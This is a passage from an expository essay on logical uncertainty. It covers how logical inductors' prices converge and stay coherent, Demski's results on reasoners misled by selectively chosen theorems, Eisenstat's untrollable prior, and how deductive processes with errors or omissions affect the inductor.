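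*Market Logic I*, an essay that sketches a similar market, gives a small example. One trader has 70 cents to bet on φ, and another has 30 cents to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, their orders cancel. The first buys one share, and the second sells one and holds the 70 cents it receives, together with its own 30, to cover the dollar it may owe. If φ then appears on the list, the buyer has $1 in every remaining world and the seller has nothing, so the seller can no longer bet against φ to keep the price at 70 cents.

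In the full algorithm, Budgeter also stops limiting purchases of φ once φ is on the list, because buying a share that pays $1 in every plausible world carries no risk. A trader that keeps selling φ well below $1 loses money in all of those worlds and eventually uses up its budget.

### Why strategies must be continuous

A trader submits a formula instead of a fixed order because MarketMaker's calculation depends on how the order would change with the price. The formula can use past and current prices, fixed fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a form of division whose divisor is never less than 1. All of these are continuous, so a tiny change in price never makes the order jump.

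Without this restriction there might be no suitable prices. Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves can produce a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could buy a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents, since χ is then true, and sell one if the price is 50 cents or more, since χ is then false. This trader would profit at any price MarketMaker set.

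A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between. For example, it might buy a full share at 49 cents, buy less as the price rises toward 50, make no trade at 50, and sell a full share only at 51. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision, although a trader can choose a finer precision each day.

*Market Logic I* allows a sharp threshold as long as the trader's order exactly at the threshold isn't fixed. With a threshold of 50 cents, the trader buys below that price, sells above it, and accepts any order between those two at exactly 50 cents. Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem covers such strategies, so balancing prices still exist, though the market needs some form of blurring at the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention a variation of this kind.

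### What the prices settle to

Over a consistent theory, the price of every sentence approaches a limit, even if the theory can neither prove nor refute the sentence. The proof describes a trader that would exploit the market if some price did not converge. If the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often, for example, the trader can repeatedly buy below 40 and sell above 60 without knowing whether φ is true.

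The strategy has to be continuous, so the trader buys and sells gradually. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and holds a full share by 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. The trader therefore makes at least 10 cents each time it buys and resells a full share.

The trader must also limit its holdings. If it bought ten shares, sold them, then bought a hundred, then a thousand, it would make money on every round, but the amount it stood to lose would grow without limit, so by definition it would not exploit the market. It therefore never holds more than one share, and its net worth never drops below −50 cents. If the price kept swinging, the trader's profits would eventually exceed any given sum. That is impossible against a logical inductor, so the price must settle.

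The limiting prices are also coherent. By a result of Haim Gaifman's from 1964, it is enough to check three conditions:

- If the theory proves φ, the limiting price of φ is 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, the limiting price of φ is 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their separate limiting prices.

If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem followed from the list by truth tables and the price had almost stopped moving, then buy one share a day and gain about 5 cents each time. For a refuted sentence, the trader would sell instead.

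For the third condition, let φ be the sentence that a certain digit of pi is a 3, and ψ the sentence that it is a 7. Suppose their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, while "φ or ψ" settles at 60. Once the list rules out both being true, a trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents and buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If the digit is a 3 or a 7, the trader owes $1 and receives $1. If it is neither, the trader owes and receives nothing. The trader keeps 10 cents in every plausible world and can do the same again the next day. If "φ or ψ" settles above 70 cents instead, the trader makes the opposite trades.

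Each of these traders has to start on the right day, so the proof hard-codes that day into the trader's program. Nobody has to be able to find the day, because the criterion covers all polynomial-time traders, including the one that contains the right number.

A logical inductor over PA becomes certain of every theorem of PA, but only in the limit. The limiting prices of the Goodstein pair add up to 1. Both lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its theory leaves undecided, even in the limit.

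Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve, and Abram Demski described an algorithm in 2012 that achieves it. If certainty about theorems were the only aim, one could give every sentence probability 0 and raise it to 1 once a proof was found. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of their approach is its prices before the limit, which can become accurate well before proofs are found.

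The coherence of the limiting prices depends on the logic built into the worlds, so the coherence theorem should also not be read as an argument for the rules of probability. *Market Logic I* points out that the framework assumes classical logic, since it values bets only in worlds that obey the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not". The essay reports an unpublished version by Sam Eisenstat based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "φ or not φ" always holds. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1.

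### What the source of theorems has to be like

The existence proof works for any deductive process, even one whose sentences contradict one another.

For the results about good behaviour, Garrabrant and colleagues also assume that the list belongs to a consistent theory and that it eventually rules out, however slowly, all and only the worlds that conflict with that theory. If the list contradicted itself, no plausible worlds would remain, as happened to Pettigrew's student, and any prices would satisfy the criterion.

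The results do not assume that the theory is sound. The algorithm could not check soundness, because it treats the basic sentences as unexplained labels. From the list it might learn that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true and that sentence 8517 is false, but not whether these sentences are about numbers or sets. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the labels could just as well stand for the bits of a webcam image.

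The definition of exploitation values a share of φ only in worlds that agree with the list, even though the share is supposed to pay $1 if φ is true. Suppose the list comes from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Every plausible world eventually makes that axiom true, so any trader that buys it below $1 shows a profit, and its price has to approach $1. A trader that sold it because it is false would show a loss.

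The framework doesn't explain why anyone should believe one formal theory over another, which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* considers a serious gap. The paper suggests that, ideally, we would believe a theory because it makes a lot of money on the market.

*Market Logic I* observes that evidence from outside the market has the same effect as an arbitrarily wealthy trader who outbids anyone trying to move a price away from its chosen value. The deductive process, which supplies this evidence, cannot lose its influence the way an ordinary trader can by repeatedly betting on falsehoods. A logical inductor therefore cannot learn from experience to give the deductive process less weight.

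### Running time and the speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". Budgeter may have to check every combination of truth values for the basic sentences involved, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional sentence. MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. If TradingFirm traded only 20 sentences and MarketMaker tried only prices in whole cents, there would be more than 10^40 lists of prices to consider, each with about a million combinations of truth values to check. The algorithm repeats this whole process every day, with one more trader each time.

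The framework also works with a smaller class of traders. If it admits only traders that finish within a fixed multiple of n² steps, for example, the prices take less time to compute but do not reflect some patterns that slower traders would have found. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest combining a limited set of fast traders with standard approximation methods for finding the prices, but they leave open whether the resulting algorithm would reason well in practice.

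A faster computer would not remove the other main cost, which is that nobody can compute how long convergence takes. Suppose there were a program that took any sentence φ and any margin, and returned a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1 if φ was a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether φ was a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
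2. Look for a margin and a later day on which the price of φ is still further from $1 than the program allows for a theorem.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof and the second finds nothing. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. One of the searches therefore always ends and gives the right answer. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that can describe computations, as PA can, so the program that predicts convergence cannot exist.

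This holds for every logical inductor. An unproved sentence that has stood at 60 cents for a billion days may still be a theorem whose price has yet to rise, and no general method can calculate how much longer one would have to wait to rule that out.

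## True theorems chosen to mislead

While a sentence remains unproved, a reasoner must judge it by the theorems she has seen, and someone else may have chosen those theorems. If she updates by conditioning, that person can push her probabilities up and down by showing her only true theorems. Abram Demski describes this problem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* and calls such a person a troll.

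### Halving the odds

Suppose a mathematician gives probability 1/2 to each of two sentences, A and B, that she thinks are unrelated. The four combinations of true and false then get 1/4 each. A troll shows her a proof that A implies B, so she rules out the combination in which A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the three equally likely combinations that remain, so its probability drops to 1/3.

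If the troll proves that A also implies C, another unrelated sentence with probability 1/2, the probability of A drops to 1/5. A third implication lowers it to 1/9, and a tenth to 1/1025. The odds on A, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, start at 1 and halve with each implication. This happens because each implication rules out half of the remaining probability that A is true and none of the probability that A is false, since "A implies B" holds automatically when A is false.

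Implications from not-A raise the probability of A. Three of them bring it from 1/9 back to 1/2, and three more take it to 8/9.

Each of these updates looks sensible, since a claim with unlikely consequences deserves less belief. Demski's real example is the Banach–Tarski theorem. It uses the axiom of choice to show that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably doubt the axiom more.

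The troll misleads her by showing her "A implies B" but not B. He picks a B that PA proves, so "A implies B" and "not-A implies B" both follow from B alone. If he showed her the proof of B, she would rule out the remaining combination in which B is false, and the probability of A would return to 1/2. A reader of Demski's post asked whether a theorem prover would do less harm if it always followed "A implies B" with "not-A implies B". In this example it would, because the two implications together are equivalent to B, so the probability of A would only move between 1/2 and 1/3.

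### The theorem and its conditions

A real reasoner may not have a convenient supply of unrelated sentences at exactly 1/2. Demski's theorem shows that the troll can always find something that works as well. The simplest version, which is mainly Scott Garrabrant's, makes three assumptions about the reasoner's probabilities:

- A program can compute them.
- They obey the probability axioms for all relations that truth tables can establish.
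- No theorem of PA has probability zero.

Then for any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can choose a sequence of PA theorems that drives the probability of x as low or as high as he likes.

To lower it, he needs a theorem t to which she gives a probability of at most 1/2 given x. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing their probabilities given x, and it would also return some answer for every other sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so such a t exists.

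When the troll shows her "x implies t", she removes the part of x's probability in which t is false. Her new odds on x are

Pr(x and t)/Pr(not-x) ≤ ½ × Pr(x)/Pr(not-x).

Joining several theorems with "and" gives another theorem, so her new probabilities still meet the three conditions and the troll can do it again. To raise the probability of x, he uses implications from not-x.

A bounded reasoner can hardly avoid meeting the first condition, and without the third she might meet a theorem that she could not condition on. The second condition is certainty about truth tables, which Garber also required. Pettigrew's reasoner need not have this certainty, so the theorem does not cover her. But her way of updating does not protect her from being misled, and the four-row example works just as well on her.

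The theorem also applies to sentences that PA decides. Even if PA proves x, the troll can make the mathematician almost certain that x is false, and she will remain so until a proof of x appears.

In Demski's own version, the reasoner conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t, and believes that whatever PA proves is true. The troll can still halve her odds, this time on "PA does not refute x", provided she gives that sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. She can't consider x more likely than "PA does not refute x", so the probability of x falls as well. To raise it, he needs her to give "PA proves x" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Demski also shows that a troll can add theorems to any she was going to see so that the probability of some sentence never settles.

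The troll doesn't have to search for good theorems. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski's follow-up from May 2016, describes a simple program that prints "x implies t" for every theorem t of PA. If x is undecidable, this one program defeats every reasoner of the kind described in the previous paragraph.

Even a reasoner with far more computing power than the troll cannot stay safe by noticing the pattern and predicting each line, so that she learns nothing from it. She would have to predict the lines so well that the probabilities she gives them, assuming that PA does not refute x, have a product above zero. A program that picked sentences at random according to her probabilities would then have some chance of producing a consistent extension of PA that settles every question in its language. No such program has any chance of doing that, so her predictions must fall short.

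The reasoner is safe if she has already proved the theorems herself, provided she didn't choose what to prove by guessing what the troll would show her next. But Demski worries more about the reasoner's own search for proofs than about other people. A theorem prover that happens to examine the consequences of x before those of not-x has the same effect on her as a troll.

### Allowing for the choice of theorem

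Demski reports a remark from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the mathematician's mistake is to ignore where the theorems come from. Someone who sees a friend take a run of blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the friend is choosing at random or picking out blue ones. Filtered evidence is true evidence that reaches a reasoner because someone or something selected it.

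Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but may leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The standard Bayesian remedy is for the buyer to condition on the arguer's choice to mention the stamp, and not just on the stamp.

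The same remedy works for theorems in a small enough case. Suppose the mathematician treats A and ten other sentences as independent and gives each probability 1/2. She knows that her source will pick at random one true implication from A to one of the ten, if there is one, and show it to her. If A is false, all ten implications are true, so the source always has something to show. If A is true, the source has something to show unless all ten sentences are false, which has probability 1/1024. She therefore learns almost nothing about A from seeing one implication, and her probability for A falls from 0.5 to about 0.4998, rather than to 1/3 as it would if she conditioned only on the implication being true. If she knows instead that the source shows every true implication on the list, and she sees all ten, her probability for A should drop to 1/1025.

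She can do this calculation because she knows how the source chooses and how many sentences it has to choose from. A mathematician usually knows neither, and in 2016 Demski had no good way to model the troll's choices.

### A prior that no order of theorems can defeat

Sam Eisenstat found a prior, or set of starting probabilities, with a crude model of the source built in. Demski presented it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The prior comes from an imaginary random process:

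1. Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights.
3. Keep it if truth tables show no contradiction with the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

A sentence's starting probability is the chance that it appears anywhere in the resulting sequence. Demski's 2012 algorithm drew sentences in much the same way. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the mathematician sees theorems. If the seventh theorem she sees is "A implies B", she conditions on the seventh sentence in the sequence being "A implies B", which is more specific than the implication itself.

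Suppose she has just seen "A implies B" and, for simplicity, that only A, not-A, B and not-B are left to draw, with equal weights. Each has a 1/4 chance of coming first. If A or not-A comes first, that settles whether A is true. If B comes first, A and not-A are still equally likely. If not-B comes first, A is ruled out. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Ordinary conditioning would lower it further, to 1/3. The drop is smaller here because the implication counts against A only when B or not-B comes first.

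The troll can't push A's probability arbitrarily close to zero, because the weights must add up to 1. If all sentences could have the same weight as A, enough implications would still do it. However many implications he has shown her, the chance that A is the next sentence in the sequence is at least A's weight. So until the theorems she has seen settle A, its probability stays between the weight of A and 1 minus the weight of not-A. If both weights are 1%, that range is 1% to 99%.

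Her probabilities also converge, even for sentences that no theorem ever settles. A reader's comment gives a careful version of the key step. If an unsettled sentence x has a weight of 1%, some finite set of sentences that includes x carries more than 99.95% of the total weight. In random draws, x then comes up before any sentence outside that set more than 95% of the time.

There are only finitely many ways to assign true and false to the sentences in the set, so after some day the theorems will rule out no more of these assignments. A later theorem can affect x only if the imaginary process draws something outside the set before it draws x. This happens less than 5% of the time, so the probability of x can't move by more than five percentage points after that day. A large enough set makes this margin as small as one likes.

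Neither this argument nor the limit depends on the order of the theorems. Two mathematicians with the same weights who eventually see the same theorems converge to the same probabilities, even if a troll chose the order for one of them. If they eventually see every theorem of PA, these limiting probabilities are coherent and give each theorem probability 1.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given threshold. For example, at most 100 can have a weight of 1% or more. If a sentence and its negation each have a weight of one in a billion, the bounds let a troll move the sentence's probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1 before it settles.

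The mathematician also learns nothing about the troll. Another comment in the same discussion says that, after a long run of selected theorems, she still expects the next one to be an ordinary random draw. In the ball pit, she would still expect the usual mix of colours after seeing a thousand blue balls. Her model of the source is wrong, but she is protected because no evidence can make her replace it with one that a troll could exploit.

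*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018) tries to let her learn more. It adds rules, which are randomly chosen programs that each accept or reject a sequence of theorems within a time limit. She discards any rule that rejects the theorems she has actually seen. A rule such as "never accept the negation of something this theorem prover has printed" can survive and influence her predictions. The time limits let her calculate roughly how long the random process must run before it produces x or its negation.

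The post acknowledges a flaw in the proposal. A rule may work for a long time and then reject both a sentence and its negation, and she then has to discard it. She therefore expects that some rules that have always held will eventually fail.

### What a computable listener cannot believe

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (March 2020), Demski argued that the problem extends beyond Eisenstat's prior. Demski considered a listener who wants to account for how a speaker selects statements, so she distinguishes "X" from "the speaker says X". She is certain that the speaker is honest, so she assigns X probability 1 given that the speaker says X. She is also open-minded, giving some probability to every program the speaker might be following.

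Suppose the speaker is in fact a program that prints the theorems of PA one by one. As it prints more of them, rival predictions about its output fail, and she eventually becomes more than 50% sure that it will go on printing exactly this list. Every theorem T is on the list, so she must be more than 50% sure that the speaker will say T. Since she believes the speaker, she must also be more than 50% sure of T. She must be less than 50% sure of every sentence that PA refutes, because its negation is a theorem. If a program could compute her probabilities, it could therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.

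The conclusion still holds if the speaker makes a few mistakes. Suppose the reasoner is 90% sure that the speaker is following the program, and thinks each line is 90% likely to be true if the speaker prints it. Her probability for each theorem must still be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Since her confidence that the speaker is following the program can grow towards certainty, the argument works for any reliability above one half.

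A commenter objected that the listener could be confident in the program without knowing what it will print. She might think that T has only a 1% chance of appearing because she hasn't run the program far enough. Demski replied that a Bayesian can't be in this position. If a hypothesis implies that T will appear on line one million, the probability of that line given the hypothesis is already 1, however long it would take to run the program that far. This reply is correct about Bayesians, but it means that the argument relies on the logical omniscience that the theory of logical uncertainty is meant to avoid.

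Another commenter blamed the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. A listener could handle a weaker condition, such as that everything the speaker says within the next thousand steps is true. Demski answered that such a listener can't consider the possibility of a perfectly honest speaker, which seems an odd limitation. That is a real drawback, but a bounded reasoner might well accept it, since she will hear only finitely many statements.

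The first commenter also doubted that the result had much to do with filtered evidence, since believing now everything the speaker will eventually say is enough to cause the conflict. Demski maintained that the conflict also requires honesty, but agreed that, as research, the result would be better presented as a limit on how far Eisenstat's prior can be extended to learn richer patterns. That reading seems right. The mathematician with ten sentences could easily allow for her source's choices. The argument rules out a computable and coherent listener who can do so for every possible program while trusting everything the speaker will ever say. Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction because it never assigns high probability to a particular program producing the theorems.

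*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from November 2023, describes a practical case in which two camps of news sources report filtered versions of the same events. A reader who comes to agree with either camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. She also doesn't know which sources are reliable, so she has to judge the sources and the events together.

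### Why a logical inductor's prices still settle

Demski had wanted reasoners to condition on proofs because he thought they should respond to a proof in the way their earlier selves would have endorsed. A reasoner who planned to respond in some other way, he argued, would want to rewrite herself. A month after the follow-up on predictable trolls, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he concluded that he had asked for too much. It is enough if she trusts her future probabilities, so that

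Pr(x | my future probability for x will be p) = p.

She can meet this condition without knowing how her future self will respond to a given proof, because the response may take more computation than she can do now. If she did know the response and trusted it, the condition would reduce to Bayesian conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs in roughly this sense.

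A logical inductor does not condition on each new theorem, so a proof of "A implies B" does not automatically change the price of A. By the convergence theorem, a troll cannot keep that price swinging forever by choosing the order of the theorems, as long as they belong to a consistent theory and a program can produce the list. This holds even if the program uses each day's prices to select the next theorem.

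Convergence is a weaker guarantee here than for Eisenstat's prior, because it does not ensure that two different orders lead to the same limiting price for an undecidable sentence. It also allows any finite number of swings, so the troll could move A's price up and down a million times before it settled.

The troll could also switch to a new sentence whenever traders had caught on to the last one. Garrabrant and colleagues partly address this by showing that if a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, one for each day, the price of each day's theorem on that day approaches $1, even if the troll withholds all the proofs for much longer. But the result does not cover theorems that no fast program can list this way, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. A troll who needs to mislead a logical inductor only once, before a single decision,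 may therefore still succeed.

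## When the deductive process is wrong or leaves things out

The troll chose his theorems to mislead, but they were all true. A deductive process can also list something false. Nobody can remove an entry once it is listed, so the only way to correct it is to add another.

Suppose the process lists the results of a program f that prints 0 or 1 for each input. On day 10 a bug in the process makes it list "f(7) = 0". Somebody fixes the bug, and on day 1,000 the process lists the right answer, "f(7) = 1".

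### A contradiction on the list

Truth tables alone don't rule out both results being true, so they reveal no contradiction in this list. Suppose that on day 1,200 the list also includes "f(7) is not both 0 and 1", which PA proves. No assignment of true and false can make all three sentences true, so no plausible world remains on that day or any later one.

This leaves the logical induction criterion with nothing to rule out:

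1. A trader exploits the market only if the plausible values of its holdings have a lower bound but no upper bound.
2. From day 1,200 on there are no plausible worlds, so only the first 1,199 days supply any values.
3. On each of those days the trader holds a finite number of shares, each worth between $0 and $1 in every world. Its net worth that day therefore has an upper bound.
4. The largest of these 1,199 bounds is an upper bound on all the values, so the trader does not exploit the market.

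Because the argument doesn't depend on the prices, every market is a logical inductor over this list, even one that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 and "1 + 1 = 3" at $1.

The logical induction criterion doesn't restrict prices over any finite number of days. So if the deductive process produces a contradiction, even as late as day one billion, and no plausible worlds remain, the inductor has no guarantee for the earlier days either.

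Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the list. It works out what fraction of an order the trader can afford in each plausible world, then scales the order by the smallest fraction. If there are no plausible worlds, there is no smallest fraction, so the scaling is undefined and a programmer would have to choose a value.

Under the usual mathematical convention, the smallest of an empty set of fractions between 0 and 1 is 1, so Budgeter approves every order in full. It still blocks traders that used up their budgets before day 1,200, but it never blocks another one. A trader that still has money on that day can sell "1 + 1 = 2" at any price forever without going broke. MarketMaker doesn't use the list, so it keeps finding prices at which TradingFirm gains almost nothing. But these prices now depend on how much weight TradingFirm gave each trader at the start, and no longer on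 which traders keep losing money.

If the programmer chooses 0 instead, all trading stops. MarketMaker gives a price above 0 only to sentences that TradingFirm might trade, so every price drops to 0, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2".

A better program would prevent the collapse by using truth tables to check whether each new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, and refusing it if it does. This is possible because each day's list is finite. At least one plausible world will always be consistent with the sentences the program keeps, and the usual theorems apply to them. But the outcome depends on the order in which sentences arrive. In the example, the program accepts "f(7) = 0" on day 10 and "f(7) = 1" on day 1,000, since truth tables show no conflict between them. On day 1,200 it refuses the true sentence that f(7) is not both, and the inductor becomes certain of both "f(7) = 0" and "f(7)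 = 1".

Allowing the process to withdraw "f(7) = 0" would cause a different problem, because traders could then lose more than their budgets. While that sentence is on the list, a share of it pays $1 in every plausible world, so Budgeter would let a trader with a $5 budget buy a million shares at 90 cents. If the process then withdrew the sentence, worlds in which it is false would become plausible again, and the trader would have lost $900,000 in those worlds. The proof that traders stay within their budgets requires that any world plausible today was also plausible on every earlier day.

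### A false axiom that never causes a contradiction

Some errors never lead to a contradiction, but others do. If the list otherwise covers all of PA, a wrong output for a computation that finishes will eventually lead to a contradiction, because PA can prove the correct output. So will a false claim that a program runs forever, because PA can trace the program's steps and prove that it stops.

A false claim that a program stops can stay on the list without causing a contradiction. Let q be the program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and stops only if it finds one. The entry "q stops" then amounts to the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which no theorem of PA contradicts. The price of this entry approaches $1, as does the price of everything that follows from it. Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent shows that q never stops, but adding that result to the list would leave no plausible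 worlds.

The false axiom "q stops" barely affects predictions about particular computations. If a computation finishes, PA proves its true result, and PA plus "q stops" cannot prove a different one without being inconsistent. So in the long run, the inductor predicts the correct output of every computation that finishes.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a program never stops, an inductor learns not to expect it to stop within any computable time limit. If the limit for day n is 2^n steps, for example, the day-n price of "q stops within 2^n steps" approaches 0. This theorem requires the inductor's theory to be consistent but not sound, so it still applies when "q stops" is on the list. The inductor becomes certain that q stops at some point, but learns not to expect this by any computable deadline. Running q will never contradict the inductor's false belief, however long it runs.

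An inductor also learns to trust its deductive process in a limited way. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the process is consistent, the inductor comes to expect it to remain consistent for any specified length of time. The list with "q stops" on it is consistent, so the inductor would trust it as much as a sound list.

### Missing theorems

A deductive process can leave out many theorems without lasting harm. Suppose it lists the axioms of PA and of first-order logic but no other theorems. Every step of a proof goes from A and "if A then B" to B, and any plausible world that makes the first two true also makes B true. Any plausible world that makes the axioms true therefore makes every theorem true, so this process eventually rules out the same worlds as one that lists every theorem.

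Leaving out an axiom, or a result that doesn't follow from the rest of the list, matters much more. The inductor then works with a weaker theory and stays uncertain about any sentence that this theory neither proves nor disproves, even a true one that a better process would have listed.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader that starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1 in total. Since the list never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would keep buying shares, and its wealth in such worlds would grow without limit. That would be exploitation, so the price cannot approach 0. A similar argument shows that it cannot approach 1.

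The limiting price may still be very close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues' lower bound is C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant and k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about C × 10^(−30). So an inductor could give a true sentence a negligible price forever because its deductive process left out one axiom.

Later entries can repair an omission but not a false entry. If the missing axiom appears on day one million, some plausible worlds still agree with it, and its price rises towards $1. The same is true of infinitely many missing axioms, such as those of ZFC, the standard theory of sets. If ZFC is consistent and an inductor starts with only the axioms of logic, its limiting price for "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true" never falls below a fixed positive number, however large n is.

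Selective omissions can also prevent the inductor from learning a pattern. Suppose the deductive process lists no axioms of arithmetic, only the values of f at even inputs, all of which are 0. A trader might guess that the odd values are also 0 and buy a share of each such sentence at 10 cents. In some plausible worlds it makes large profits, but in others every share is worthless and its losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that prices will extend the pattern to odd inputs. Even if the process deliberately hides every value of 1, its silence about an input doesn't count as evidence, because it rules out no worlds.

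### Listing reports instead of theorems

The bug on day 10 caused lasting damage because the process listed "f(7) = 0" as a fact. It could instead have listed "the prover printed 'f(7) = 0'", which remained true after the correction. The list can then contain both this report and "f(7) = 1" without contradiction.

A report that the prover printed a claim about f(7) has no bearing on f(7) unless something connects what the prover prints with what is true. A small trusted core, such as a slow but simple proof checker that eventually settles each claim, can connect them. Only the core then adds the claim or its negation to the list. If the prover is a deterministic program, PA can also prove which claims it prints, so a core that lists the theorems of PA supplies the reports too.

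Suppose that one in 50 of the prover's claims is false. A theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about sequences with no detectable pattern then gives the price of a new claim, under these conditions:

- A program can write out the nth claim in time polynomial in n.
- The core eventually proves or refutes every claim and never contradicts itself.
- In the long run 98% of the claims are true. The proportion is also 98% in every infinite selection of claims that a polynomial-time method can make, even if the method uses the market's prices or gives some claims more weight than others.

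Under these conditions, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 98 cents. Each claim's price later goes to $1 or $0, once the core has settled the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with remote digits of pi, where the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Applying the theorem to a fallible prover needs no new mathematics.

"True" here means "proved by the core". If the core approves half of the prover's false claims but never contradicts itself, it approves 99% of all claims, and the price approaches 99 cents.

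The condition about selections is hard to meet. If the prover is wrong on exactly every 50th claim, the inductor learns this and its prices approach $0 for those claims and $1 for the others. Now suppose a tenth of the claims have long proofs and 11% of these are false, while only 1% of the rest are. The overall error rate is still one in 50. But a version of the theorem that allows the frequency to vary implies that, if nothing else helps to predict the errors, prices approach 89 cents for claims with long proofs and 99 cents for the others.

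Bugs can also make errors come in long runs. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a sequence of clusters containing 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on the parity of a remote digit of pi. One can think of each cluster as the output of one release of the prover, which either works or doesn't. The proportion of true claims never converges, because each new cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

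A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by limiting how many claims it counts from any period when the core has not caught up. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the price of each new claim approaches 50 cents. A record of 50-cent prices looks terrible after a billion true claims in a row, but nobody with the same resources could have done better.

Another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems applies whatever pattern the errors follow, provided the core settles each claim before the inductor has to price the next one. The average price then gets closer and closer to the proportion of claims that are true. The prices are therefore right on average, but each price is not necessarily a good estimate.

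A deductive process has to be computable, so these theorems cover only errors that a program could reproduce, which excludes random hardware faults. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an inductor could be built to receive one random bit each day, but they don't give the details.

The theorems also don't cover claims that the core can never settle. If the core lists only PA's theorems and the prover prints Goodstein's theorem, a 98% success rate on other claims does not force the inductor's price for this one to be near 98 cents. A person might reasonably extend her trust to it, but no trader can be sure of profiting from that trust, because the list never shows whether the prover was right.

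### Learning without certainty

Another approach is to stop treating any evidence as certain. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that the standard Bayesian account assumes someone is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false. Someone who reads a proof with a hidden gap doesn't satisfy that assumption.

Jeffrey's rule lets her become more confident in a lemma L without becoming certain of it. If reading a proof changes her credence in L to q, her new credence in another claim T is

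q × Pr(T | L) + (1 − q) × Pr(T | not-L).

Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in L, and her credence in T is 0.9 given L and 0.2 given not-L. Her credence in T is then 0.55. If the proof raises her credence in L to 0.98, her credence in T rises to 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.89. If she later notices a gap and her credence in L drops to 0.6, her credence in T drops to 0.62.

The rule doesn't determine q. It also assumes that, for every claim T, reading the proof leaves Pr(T | L) and Pr(T | not-L) unchanged. This assumption fails when she also learns something about the source of the proof.

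Suppose a reasoner runs a proof of L through a proof checker, and let B be the claim that the checker has a bug. Before she sees the verdict, learning B would not change her credence in L, so Pr(B | L) = Pr(B | not-L). The checker accepts the proof, and she uses Jeffrey's rule to raise her credence in L to 0.98. The rule leaves Pr(B | L) and Pr(B | not-L) unchanged, so they are still equal and B is still independent of L. If she then discovers the bug and conditions on it, her credence in L stays at 0.98. Critics of Jeffrey's rule regard this as a serious fault, since the discovery ought to undermine her confidence.

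She could make a second Jeffrey update that brings L back down, but the rule gives her no reason to. Or she could use a separate sentence for "the checker accepted the proof" and condition on that from the start, so that she can treat the verdict as weaker evidence if there is a bug. But this is the method of listing reports again, and it requires her to be certain that the checker accepted the proof.

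Jeffrey did not think people were always obliged to use his rule. He called his general position radical probabilism. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

Partly because of logical inductors, Demski defended the view in 2020 that a rational change of mind need not follow from conditioning or Jeffrey's rule. On this view, someone can revise her credences in other ways, as long as nobody can reliably profit from the changes and she trusts her later credences more than her present ones.

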